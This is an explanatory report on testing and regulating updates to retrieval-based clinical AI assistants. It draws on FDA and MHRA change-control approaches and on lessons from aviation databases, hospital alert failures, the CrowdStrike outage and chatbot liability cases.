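SmartGuideline, from the company AutoMedica, is one such assistant. It answers doctors' questions using guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS), and the British National Formulary (BNF), a standard reference on medicines and their doses. AutoMedica tested it in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with companies on the problems of regulating AI medical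 devices.

### Two versions of one assistant

UK doctors received clinical questions at random and answered them with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which system they were using. Evaluators checked every answer by hand. They counted hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, and omissions, where the system gave no answer or wrongly reported that it lacked the information.

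| | SmartGuideline | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First version: hallucinations | 0 of 413 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| First version: omissions | 35 of 413 (8.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Second version: hallucinations | 0 of 436 | 23 of 436 (5.3%) |
| Second version: omissions | 5 of 436 (1.1%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

AutoMedica had calculated that it needed at least 203 answers from each system. ChatGPT-4o gave only 80 in the first round, so its true hallucination rate could have been between about 3% and 15%. The second round was large enough and gave a similar rate, so SmartGuideline's advantage is probably real. But the comparison was with a general chatbot from 2024, and AutoMedica was testing its own product.

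The assistant's first version could search only NICE guidelines, although many of the questions were about prescribing or side effects. The MHRA says performance improved significantly once AutoMedica added some of the BNF's drug data, but doesn't give a figure for this improvement.

The fall in omissions from 8.5% to 1.1% can't be attributed to the BNF data alone, because the first version had other problems. It did little rephrasing of questions, and its strict safety rules made it struggle with slightly different wording. A reply of "not enough information" counted as an omission only if the information was available, so missing drug data may explain few of the 35 omissions. To measure the effect of the BNF data, AutoMedica would have had to run the same software with and without that data.

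The second version still left out some information depending on how a question was worded. It performed well when asked for "signs that indicate need for referral for venous leg ulcer disease", but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria" for the same disease. A regression test that contained only the first question would have missed the failure.

Neither count clearly covers an incomplete answer. Suppose the assistant correctly gives the usual dose of a drug but omits the lower dose for patients with kidney disease, because the search didn't return that passage. It has responded and invented nothing. The evaluators may have caught such answers, since the study's main measure of effectiveness was the rate of accurate responses, but the published results don't include that rate.

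### What no hallucinations in 413 tests can support

Finding no hallucinations in 413 answers doesn't mean that the rate is zero. Let $p$ be the true rate. If the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in 413 of them is $(1-p)^{413}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{413}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/413}\approx 0.7\%$$

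The shortcut $3/n$ gives almost the same result because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A group of hospitals that asked 1,000 questions a week could get up to seven hallucinations a week, and this would still be consistent with the test result.

The first round is only indirect evidence about the second version, because the two versions had different documents and software. This is a reason not to combine the rounds, even though no hallucinations in 849 answers would halve the bound to 0.35%.

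The bound also holds only if the test questions resemble the ones doctors will ask. AutoMedica's questions came from NICE guidance and the BNF, so the corpus should usually have contained an answer, at least after both were added. On a ward, doctors will also ask about things neither source covers, and a language model may then be more likely to answer from what it learned in training.

After a guideline changes, the questions that matter most are those about the new version, and the bound is much weaker for them. If they make up 5% of all questions, about 20 of the 413 tests covered that guideline. Twenty tests without a hallucination give an upper bound of about 14% on the hallucination rate, and the system answered those 20 from the old text.

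AutoMedica also scored the risks under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. For each system, it multiplied the highest likelihood score by the highest severity score. ChatGPT-4o scored 3 × 3 = 9, and SmartGuideline scored 2 × 1 = 2. AutoMedica gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest severity score because it found none. Finding none is evidence that hallucinations are rare, but it doesn't show that they would be harmless. If they were as severe as ChatGPT-4o's, SmartGuideline would score 2 × 3 = 6.

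### Ten answers to the same question

AutoMedica also asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each and measured how similar the answers were. Two measures of similarity in meaning gave 94% and 97%, while measures of shared wording gave lower scores. The MHRA concluded that most of the variation was in phrasing rather than content.

Average similarity is a poor way to detect dangerous differences between answers. "Give 5 mg twice a day" and "give 50 mg twice a day" would probably score as very similar, though one dose is ten times the other. A better check would extract the drug, dose and frequency from each answer and compare them.

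The 10,000 answers already provide the baseline for measuring excess answer churn, so they would be more useful if AutoMedica kept them and repeated the test after a guideline update.

### Adding each hospital's own guidance

Before the trials, AutoMedica consulted 30 healthcare professionals from Imperial College London and its associated hospitals. They told the company that a truly useful tool would also have to include local trust guidance. Trusts are NHS organisations that run hospitals or other services, and they may have their own rules on, for example, which antibiotic to try first.

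With local guidance, every trust would have a different corpus. The correct answer at one hospital could be wrong at another, and a local document could push a national one out of the prompt. To support a bound of 0.7% at each of ten trusts, AutoMedica would need 413 clean tests per trust, or 4,130 in all. It could reduce the work by first comparing search results across trusts and testing only the questions whose results differ.

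Doctors would also need to know whether an answer came from national or local guidance. AutoMedica held a workshop with 19 trainee GPs, and their feedback included a suggestion to highlight this. More than a quarter of the trainees also saw a potential for bias in the answers. In discussion, they attributed this more to the guidelines than to the model. They felt the guidelines didn't always represent diverse populations, which AutoMedica can't fix by changing its software.

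### Agreeing on changes in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make without a new submission, and how it will test them. The regulator could instead review SmartGuideline again after every update, but neither side would have time for this each month.

US law has provided for these plans since December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published advice on writing them for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025 under the same title. Officials stressed in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the plans are optional. A manufacturer without one can still submit each significant change for review.

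The 2024 guidance divides a plan into three parts.

In the **description of modifications**, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes and states how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. A change to local trust guidance would apply only at certain sites, and the manufacturer would have to explain which local conditions justify it.

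The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria set in advance. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release the update.

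The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative impact of making them all.

The FDA gives invented examples of changes that fall outside a plan. In one, a manufacturer has permission to retrain a patient monitor so that it gives fewer false alarms. The retrained monitor turns out to predict a patient's decline, which the old one couldn't. The manufacturer must make a new submission before claiming that the monitor can do this, even though the device has improved, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Changes also fall outside a plan if they extend a device to a new group of patients or let patients use software meant for healthcare staff.

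In another example, a manufacturer of ventilator software makes the change it had planned but doesn't use the agreed method to establish the correct results. This also requires a new submission. By the same logic, a company that had promised to have pharmacists write the answers for its test questions would need a new submission before using a language model to write them instead. Departing from a plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law.

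### Whether the guidance reaches reference documents

The 2024 guidance doesn't mention retrieval or reference documents. Its term "reference standard" means the best available way to establish the truth about a patient, such as a panel of experts. The guidance defines three kinds of data, for training, tuning and testing a model, and a clinical guideline that the model reads when it answers a question is none of these. The FDA says that most of the plans it had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning, and that it wrote many of its recommendations for them.

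A plan could still cover documents. The FDA defines a PCCP by changes to a device, not only to a model, and it doesn't present its list of suitable changes as complete. If a manufacturer describes the corpus as part of the device, replacing a guideline changes the device. Many of the FDA's questions for manufacturers also apply to a corpus with little alteration:

| What the FDA asks | What it would mean for a corpus |
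|---|---|
| Will the manufacturer remove obsolete data? | when withdrawn guidelines leave the index |
| How does it prevent malicious additions or deletions? | who can write to the corpus |
| How will users see the version when they review outputs? | the snapshot and guideline edition under each answer |
| Can it roll back an update? | whether the previous snapshot is still available |
| How will it retrain the model? | no equivalent, though the plan needs rules for chunking and embedding |

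The guidance has a more serious gap for small changes. A PCCP is for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, such as those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can make smaller changes without a plan or a submission if it documents them. It has to judge for itself which changes are small, and a single new document will usually look small. The shop's Christmas page would have passed as a minor change. A new guideline on wound dressings could do the same damage if it pushed the guideline on leg ulcers out of the prompt.

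A manufacturer can therefore probably include corpus updates in a plan, but it would be wise to ask the FDA first, which it can do before submitting the device.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, according to the paper, these devices can evolve through changes to models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails. This list comes closer to covering document changes than the 2024 guidance does, but a retrieval strategy is how a system searches, and it can stay the same even if every document changes.

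The paper also questions the usual way of testing. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's concern that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for tests on a representative sample to be practical. The 0.7% bound depends on such a sample.

The FDA describes its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as neither draft nor final guidance, so none of this is policy yet. The agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper for readers to answer, including some about monitoring devices after release.

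### The views of a British workshop

UK device law doesn't yet include PCCPs, though the MHRA supports their use. In February 2026 it invited people from industry, the NHS, regulators and universities to try applying PCCPs to three AI products. One was NHS Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views and isn't a statement of MHRA policy.

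For systems like NHS Safe Summarisation, the delegates judged three kinds of change differently:

| Change | Delegates' view |
|---|---|
| refining the prompt | likely to be lower risk, and perhaps manageable within a plan |
| adding trusted documents or policies | may improve quality, but probably still needs structured evaluation |
| moving to another version of the foundation model | higher risk, and likely to fall outside a plan in most cases |

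Their caution about trusted documents is sensible, since the shop's Christmas page was accurate too.

Some documents could also change what a device is for. Suppose a company whose assistant is approved for adults adds the BNF for Children to the corpus. The assistant can now give children's doses, although the software is the same. The delegates agreed that extending a device from adults to children would probably be a significant change that needs reassessment.

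They also thought a plan should govern planned changes to the product itself, while monitoring or local management should deal with outside changes that affect its performance. The design of a guideline assistant determines which kind of change an edit to a guideline is. If the assistant reads guidelines directly from the publisher's website, an edit by the publisher is an outside change, and the manufacturer may learn of it only afterwards. If the manufacturer imports the guidelines into a pinned snapshot, the same edit becomes a change to the product, which the manufacturer can test before release.

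The delegates strongly agreed that regulators need to consider cumulative change, because many minor updates can together turn a device into something quite different. They weren't sure when cumulative change should lead to a new assessment, or when it makes a device a new product. But they thought a plan should define how the manufacturer tracks successive updates and when their combined effect requires a reassessment.

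### A plan for monthly guideline updates

A company could write such a plan for an assistant that uses NICE guidelines and the BNF to answer hospital doctors' questions about adult patients. The assistant and the numbers below are invented, and a real manufacturer would have to justify its own figures to the regulator.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted sources | current NICE guidelines for adults and the current BNF, taken directly from the publishers |
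| Permitted changes | monthly replacement of old editions, removal of withdrawn ones, and new guidelines in specialties already covered |
| Not permitted | other publishers, guidance on children, or a new chunking rule, embedding model, reranker or language model |
| Standing test | 3,000 real questions from doctors, with no dangerous answers |
| Test of changed recommendations | five new questions for each one and ten answers to each question, all giving the new advice and its exceptions |
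| Unanswered questions | at most 2% of those the corpus can answer, and at most one percentage point more than in the originally approved version |
| Rollback | return to the previous snapshot within an hour, with the changed topics blocked |
| Cumulative-change trigger | full reassessment after 12 months, or when excess answer churn against the originally approved version reaches 10 points |
| Monitoring | the snapshot date under every answer, a button for reporting errors, and a weekly review of 100 live answers |

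If none of the answers to 3,000 questions is dangerous, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of dangerous answers. If a doctor needs two minutes to check an answer, checking them all takes 100 hours. Each month, the manufacturer needs new answers only to the questions whose retrieved chunks have changed. If there are 300 of these, checking one answer to each takes ten hours.

The test of changed recommendations is needed because the standing questions may not cover the new text. If the publishers change 30 recommendations in a month, the test produces 1,500 answers. Software can check each answer for the required dose and exceptions, and a pharmacist can read those that fail and a sample of those that pass. If the manufacturer uses a second language model for the check, it should consider the delegates' warning that an evaluating model may share the blind spots of the system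 it evaluates.

With a limit of zero dangerous answers, the manufacturer would often fail the test even if the system's true rate were well below the bound. If the true rate were 0.05%, half the bound, the system would still give at least one dangerous answer in 78% of full tests on 3,000 fresh questions. The plan therefore has to specify what happens after a failed test.

The FDA's approach is to withhold a failed change. That is safe for a retrained model, because the old model is as good as it was. But old guidelines can become dangerous when the medical evidence changes, so withholding an update can also harm patients. A better approach would be to release the parts of the update that passed, block the topics that failed, and have the assistant send doctors directly to the publisher for those topics.

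Rollback has the same problem. If the BNF has halved a maximum dose for safety reasons, returning to last month's snapshot brings the old dose back, so the plan blocks the changed topics during a rollback. The MHRA's delegates thought that the fallback for some systems might have to be working without AI, and noted that this can be difficult once staffing and workflows depend on the software. The hospital should therefore practise looking up doses without the assistant.

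### Small changes that add up

A manufacturer that compares each update only with the previous version can miss a steady decline. Suppose 1.1% of questions go unanswered in the approved version, as in SmartGuideline's second round, and each monthly update adds half a percentage point. If the rule allows an increase of half a point a month, every update passes, but after a year the rate is 7.1%, close to the 8.5% of SmartGuideline's first version.

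The plan has two limits that would stop this decline. The 2% ceiling would block the second update, which would bring the rate to 2.1%. Even without the ceiling, the one-point limit on the total rise since approval would block the third update, because the rise would then be 1.5 points. The limit on the total rise matters more for a system that started at 0.2%, because its third update would bring the rate to only 1.7%, which is under the ceiling but 1.5 points above the original.

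The plan measures changes in the answers to decide when to trigger a reassessment. Counting replaced chunks would be easier, but such counts predicted changed answers poorly in Ning and Li's experiment. If lasting changes in the advice affect 1.5% of the answers each month, the plan triggers a reassessment in the seventh month.

Many of those changes will be correct, but they still count towards the trigger because the original assessment covered answers that the assistant no longer gives. A reassessment doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong.

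Measures of accuracy need more care, because the right answers change too. The assistant would lose points for following new guidelines if the manufacturer scored every version against the first year's answers, but scores from different years wouldn't be comparable if the manufacturer kept rewriting the questions. The workshop's delegates saw this problem in Eye2Gene, a research tool that helps identify inherited eye diseases from scans and genetic data. They agreed that its test set would probably have to change as the tool covered more genes, but noted that this would also change the agreed reference point.

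To test a guideline assistant, the manufacturer can keep the same questions and record when each answer was correct. It scores the original version against the guidelines in force when the regulator approved it, and the current version against today's guidelines. If the original version answered 98% of the questions correctly, the current version might have to answer at least 97% correctly. The manufacturer can put questions on new treatments in a separate set, so that they don't hide a decline on the original questions.

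Doctors may also change how they use the assistant, even if its documents stay the same. The delegates worried that people review a system's output less thoroughly as they get used to it. They suggested watching for signs such as shorter review times or less feedback, but warned that these can have other causes. The manufacturer could track how often doctors open the cited source. If doctors rarely do so by the end of the year, each wrong answer is more dangerous than it was at the start, and testing the assistant's answers won't detect that.

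### Corrections that cannot wait for the next update

Suppose the BNF's publisher discovers that a dose is ten times too high and corrects it the same day. An assistant with monthly updates would keep reporting the old dose for 15 days on average, and up to a month, even if testing took no time. If doctors asked about the drug four times a day, they would receive about 60 wrong answers in those 15 days.

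A plan for routine updates isn't designed for this kind of correction. According to the MHRA's workshop report, PCCPs are not generally meant for responding to device failures, and delegates wanted clearer guidance on when a corrective action becomes a significant change. In the United States, a manufacturer that released the correction without the tests in its plan could be departing from the plan, and could also be selling a device it knows gives a dangerous dose.

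The manufacturer could reduce the conflict by putting an emergency procedure in the plan. The manufacturer would block the topic within hours of a safety notice, so that the assistant refused to answer and sent doctors to the corrected page. Over the next two days, it would test the corrected text with new questions about the drug, rerun the searches for the standing questions, and check every answer whose chunks had changed. If those tests passed, it would lift the block and run the full test at the next monthly update.

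Blocking a topic causes omissions, but a doctor who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere. AutoMedica concluded that its omissions carried no clinical risk, because the system gave the doctor nothing on which to base a decision. This understates the risk, since a doctor in an emergency may lose time, but an omission is probably much less dangerous than a confident answer with ten times the correct dose.

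The block should cover the question as well as the faulty document. If the manufacturer only deletes the page, the search returns the next-best chunk instead. That chunk might describe a similar drug with a different dose, and the model could answer from it.

It isn't clear how regulators would treat this procedure. The FDA accepts only specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and nobody can predict which dosing errors will be found next year. A manufacturer could argue that the procedure is specific even though the drug is unknown, because the plan limits it to corrections that the publisher has already made. The case for the temporary block is stronger, since the block adds no medical advice and the manufacturer can test it on any drug before an emergency.

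## Data updates in aviation, hospital software and computer security

Aviation regulators already have a way to approve a product whose data changes every month. Airlines load a new navigation database into their aircraft every 28 days, with changes to routes, radio beacons and runways, and nobody recertifies the flight software each time. Hospitals and security companies also update data in software they have already tested, but with weaker controls, and some of those updates have caused serious failures.

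### New routes in the same flight computer

Aircraft systems have relied on navigation databases since the 1970s. The US Federal Aviation Administration had no means of overseeing these databases until 2005, according to its 2016 circular *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases*.

Companies can choose to have the FAA treat each new database as a change to the aircraft's equipment, but they then need approval for every update that could affect safety. The FAA doesn't expect this to work for large databases, or for any that change more often than about once a year.

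The FAA recommends checking how a supplier produces its data instead. The standard for this is DO-200B, equivalent to the European ED-76A. A supplier that meets it can get a letter of acceptance. With the right kind of letter, new data can go into aircraft without a separate approval each time, much as a PCCP lets a manufacturer make changes agreed in advance.

Whether an update is routine depends on the data quality requirements that the supplier and the data's user have agreed on. For a waypoint, a named position on a route, these could include how accurate the coordinates must be, how many decimal places they need and which field each number belongs in. Adding a new waypoint that meets the requirements is a routine update. If the supplier wants to deliver fewer decimal places, that changes the requirements, and the equipment's manufacturer has to assess the effect on the equipment.

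There are two types of letter. A Type 1 letter covers the supplier's process but not whether the data suits any particular equipment. The FAA (2023) gave one to Boeing Digital Aviation Solutions for a database in XML, a general-purpose file format. A Type 2 letter also lists the equipment that can use the data, and its holder can supply airlines directly.

Europe has required aeronautical database suppliers to be certified since 1 January 2019. Certification replaced voluntary letters, according to *Aeronautical Database Suppliers*, a page from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An airline that uses a database in certified equipment should get it from a certified Type 2 provider or a recognised equivalent. EASA certifies the organisation, not the data, according to its page *Is a DAT certificate issued per organisation or per office?* The certificate has no end date. For example,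 EASA's *Service Provider Certificate* (2026) for Lufthansa Systems FlightNav remains valid while the company complies with the rules.

Whether these rules apply to data depends on how it is used. An airport map must come from a certified provider if an airline loads it into certified cockpit equipment, but not if pilots view it on a separate device for which the airline is responsible. A medical regulator could similarly require assurance for a guideline that an assistant retrieves to answer questions, but not for the same guideline when a doctor reads it on a website.

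The rules change much more slowly than the data. In June 2024, EUROCAE, the European body that writes these standards, replaced ED-76A with *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024). The American equivalent, DO-200C, came out the same month. The FAA (2025) estimated that its circular on the new standard would be ready in September 2027, about 42 database updates after the standard's release.

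### Who answers for each link

Navigation data usually passes through several organisations before it reaches a pilot, and the FAA's circular gives each of them its own duties:

| Link | What it does | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| State | publishes official data on its airspace and airports | the quality of the original data, under international rules instead of DO-200B |
| Data provider | collects and processes the data | meeting the agreed requirements and protecting the data from corruption |
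| Equipment manufacturer | converts the data for its own equipment | showing that the requirements suit what the equipment does |
| Airline | loads the database | having all the data its flights need, and making sure it is valid for the period of use |

A provider doesn't have to validate data again if it comes from a State's official publication or from a supplier with a letter. This avoids repeated work, but an error in the original data could pass down the whole chain, so the FAA recommends checks wherever possible. The airline is ultimately responsible for ensuring that the data is good enough for its intended use.

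The supplier provides a release statement with each database. The statement gives the status of the supplier's letter, any departures from the agreed requirements and any alterations to the data. The airline must review the statement before loading the database. If the supplier confirms an error that could affect safety, it must tell its customers and the FAA within 72 hours. It must also audit its own process at least once a year.

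An airline can add its own data, called tailored data, for which it alone is responsible. The supplier must not pass this data to anyone else. A company whose assistant includes local guidance from several hospital trusts could adopt the same rule, so that one trust's choice of antibiotic never appears in answers given to another trust.

A corpus owner could also issue release statements for ordinary documents and report errors in them promptly. The circular lists duties but doesn't evaluate how well they work, so it doesn't show how many data errors still reach aircraft.

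### The thyroid alert that stopped

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes malfunctions in the clinical decision support software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which gives doctors reminders and warnings as they use patients' records. The people who maintained the hospital's drug codes and the people who wrote safety alerts had no reliable way to coordinate their changes.

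One alert concerned amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. It suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. The alert's rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009, the drug's code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

The alert stopped gradually. Patients already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so their doctors still received alerts. Patients who started the drug after the change weren't due for an alert in the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it with the new one. Anyone who tested the alert on a record with the old code would have seen it work.

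The fault lasted more than three years. In February 2013, while Wright was demonstrating the system for a study comparing products, the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The team fixed the fault the next day.

Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a statistical model to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for weekends and growth over time. They expected 33,293 alerts during the fault and counted 23,519, so about 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected would be smaller, because one patient can trigger the alert many times. The estimate also doesn't show how many patients missed a test or were harmed.

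The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and found that one for lead tests in two-year-olds had stopped for 850 days. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by mistake, and left their values blank, so the rule could never be true. The manual change log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty. Wright and colleagues had to have old backup tapes restored to find out what had happened. A deployer without snapshots of its corpus would have the same trouble tracing a change, and might have no backups to restore.

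Another fault produced too many alerts. After a server restarted, an outside drug-classification service listed no drugs in the antiplatelet group, which includes aspirin. The software then advised doctors to prescribe such drugs to heart patients who were already taking them. Users began complaining almost immediately, but the hospital needed several weeks to find and fix the cause. Wright and colleagues estimate 69,592 unnecessary alerts in 19 days.

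A chunk that drops out of a prompt is more like the missing thyroid alert, because users don't see what they should have received. A deployer could make graphs like the hospital's by counting how often each important chunk reaches the model each week. In the shop example, the count for the page on faulty electrical goods would fall after the Christmas page arrived. The shop would have to allow for more customers asking about presents in December. It should also compare each count with an expected number, because a slow decline like the amiodarone alert's is easy to miss on a graph.

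Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital executives in charge of medical software. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 18 reported malfunctions linked to changes in codes or data fields. Twenty-four learned of malfunctions from users, while only nine found any through ongoing testing. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and people who had seen such problems may have been more likely to reply.

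Later studies make it less likely that the Boston hospital was unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including problems after updates to codes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases. These cases involved the lists that record how patients take a drug, such as by mouth or by injection, and led to both false and missing alerts.

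The 2016 study recommends tools that show which rules a code change will affect. For amiodarone, this could have been as simple as searching every rule for code 40. The alert's logic was sound, but the hospital needed a record of what the alert depended on.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike, a security company, used software to check its data files before release. On 19 July 2024, one of those files still crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* gives the number as more than 8 million and says the machines restarted repeatedly.

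CrowdStrike's Falcon product includes a program called a sensor that runs on customers' computers. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new sensor code and by sending out small content files that specify which patterns of activity the existing sensor looks for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this content as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver".

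In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new kind of pattern to the sensor. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This caused no problems at first because the early patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor didn't need to read the missing one.

| When | Condition in the 21st field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the sensor release | wildcard | passed |
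| First content files sent to customers | wildcard | no crashes |
| 19 July 2024 | a specific pattern | the sensor read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed |

The Content Validator, the software that checked content files before release, compared the new file with the definition. Both had 21 fields, so the file passed, but nobody had checked that the definition matched the code.

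New sensor code went through a much longer process. CrowdStrike ran functional, stress and other tests, then put each release through Microsoft's certification programme for Windows. Certification used the content files that were current at the time, so it provided evidence about how the code worked with those files, but not with the later July file. A test of a RAG system has the same limit if someone adds documents afterwards.

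Content files had fewer safeguards. CrowdStrike had stress-tested one example of the new kind of pattern, but it didn't run each later pattern through the sensor's own software before release. It also didn't stage content updates by sending them to a few machines before the rest.

Labeling the file as data did not make it less dangerous. Aviation is stricter on this point. The FAA's circular on navigation databases excludes configuration files and lookup tables that adapt equipment to a particular aircraft, so a manufacturer can't use a letter of acceptance to update them.

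CrowdStrike's analysis lists six weaknesses and what the company did about each:

| Weakness | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|
| The definition and the code had different numbers of fields | a check when the company builds the sensor, in use from 27 July |
| The sensor could read past the end of its list | a check on the length of the list, added on 25 July, and code that supplies all 21 values |
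| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | tests with a specific pattern in every field |
| The validator relied on the definition | a check, due by 19 August, that content doesn't use more fields than the sensor supplies |
| Later patterns skipped the test in the sensor's software | a test for every new pattern |
| Content had no staged rollout | release to a small test group first, then to larger groups in turn, with a way to go back |

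Customers also gained more control over when and where they receive content. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that the company hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. The report is the company's account of its own failure, but it is unusually detailed and includes memory contents from a crashed machine, which other engineers can examine.

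The staged rollout is the most useful change for faults that nobody has foreseen. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. However, machines in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack. An urgent correction to a drug dose involves the same choice between limiting the damage from a fault and reaching everyone quickly.

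A staged rollout would help a RAG system less, because a wrong answer is harder to notice than a crashed computer. Suppose the shop gets 5,000 questions a month about faulty goods and gives the new snapshot to 1% of customers for a day. About two of those questions would reach it, and the customers who asked them may not realise that the answers are wrong. The shop still has to compare old and new answers before release.

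### Why documents are harder to check

DO-200B describes data by seven characteristics. Most of them have an equivalent for documents, and the shop's Christmas page does well on those:

| Characteristic | For a waypoint | For the Christmas page |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the position is within a stated distance of the true one | its statements about presents are true |
| Resolution | the coordinates have enough decimal places | no clear equivalent |
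| Assurance level | stricter checks where an error could do more harm | unclear, because the harm depends on which answers the page affects |
| Traceability | the supplier can show where the position came from | the shop knows who wrote the page |
| Timeliness | the position is valid for the period of use | the page is current |
| Completeness | the database has every waypoint the flight needs | the page covers everything about returning presents |
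| Format | each number is in the agreed field | the software can read and index the page |

The page still led to the wrong answer about the kettle, because it outranked a better page for that question.

A flight computer normally finds a waypoint by its identifier. Let $f(x,K)$ be the record it finds for identifier $x$ in database $K$. If the supplier adds a record $d$ with a different identifier, the result for $x$ stays the same:

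$$f(x,\,K\cup\{d\}) = f(x,\,K)$$

A retriever ranks chunks instead. Let $s(q,d)$ be the score of a new chunk $d$ for question $q$, and let $s_k(q)$ be the question's cutoff, which was 0.79 for the kettle. With an exact search, and if the old chunks keep their scores, the results are certain to stay the same only if the new chunk scores below the cutoff:

$$s(q,d) < s_k(q) \;\Rightarrow\; R_k(q,\,K\cup\{d\}) = R_k(q,\,K)$$

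This condition depends on $q$, so the team can't check it for everything a customer might ask.

The first equation is a simplification, because navigation records also refer to each other. A route, for example, consists of waypoints, so deleting a waypoint can break the route. But the specification can define these links, and software can check them all before release.

Free text also has no useful equivalent of an engineer's decision that a position may be wrong by ten metres, because small edits can change the meaning more than large ones. Removing the word "not" can reverse a rule, while rewriting a whole paragraph may change nothing that matters.

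Structured data can still fail, as the drug code and the 21st field did, but once people understood those failures, they could prevent a repeat of each with a simple check. The hospital could search its rules for the old code, and CrowdStrike could count the fields. The shop can't write a similar rule to reject every page that could displace a better one.

A deployer can reduce the problem by moving some facts out of free text. A hospital could keep maximum doses in a table, with fields for the drug, route, age group, amount, unit and dates of validity. Software could check every row against set limits and show the dose exactly as entered, without the language model rewriting it. Advice on when to refer a patient would have to stay as text, and the hospital would test it with questions.

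The table would need tests too, because the nine malfunctions from 2022 involved one of these fields, the route by which a patient takes a drug. The software would also have to choose the right row for a doctor's question. A correct adult dose would still be dangerous if the doctor had asked about a child.

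## Who is responsible for the documents

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could still apply for a refund of the difference within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page on the same website, where the rule was that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week, and did not get the refund.

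In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

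Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the other page. Rivers replied that customers could not know which part of the site was accurate. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal's reasoning would also apply to a RAG assistant. If the assistant gave a wrong answer, the deployer couldn't defend itself by showing that the right document was in the corpus. The decision doesn't establish that Air Canada's chatbot used RAG. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release.

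A deployer that tests each snapshot and logs what the system retrieves could at least show what care it had taken. The decision gives no guidance on how much care would be enough, and one small-claims case is weak evidence of how other courts will rule.

### A false claim in Google's search summaries

UTS (2026), a post from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a temporary injunction that two publishers obtained from the Munich Regional Court over Google's AI Overviews. When someone searched for either company and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", the summary wrongly linked the company to scams.

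Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this argument because readers could understand the summary on its own and had no sign that it was unreliable. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

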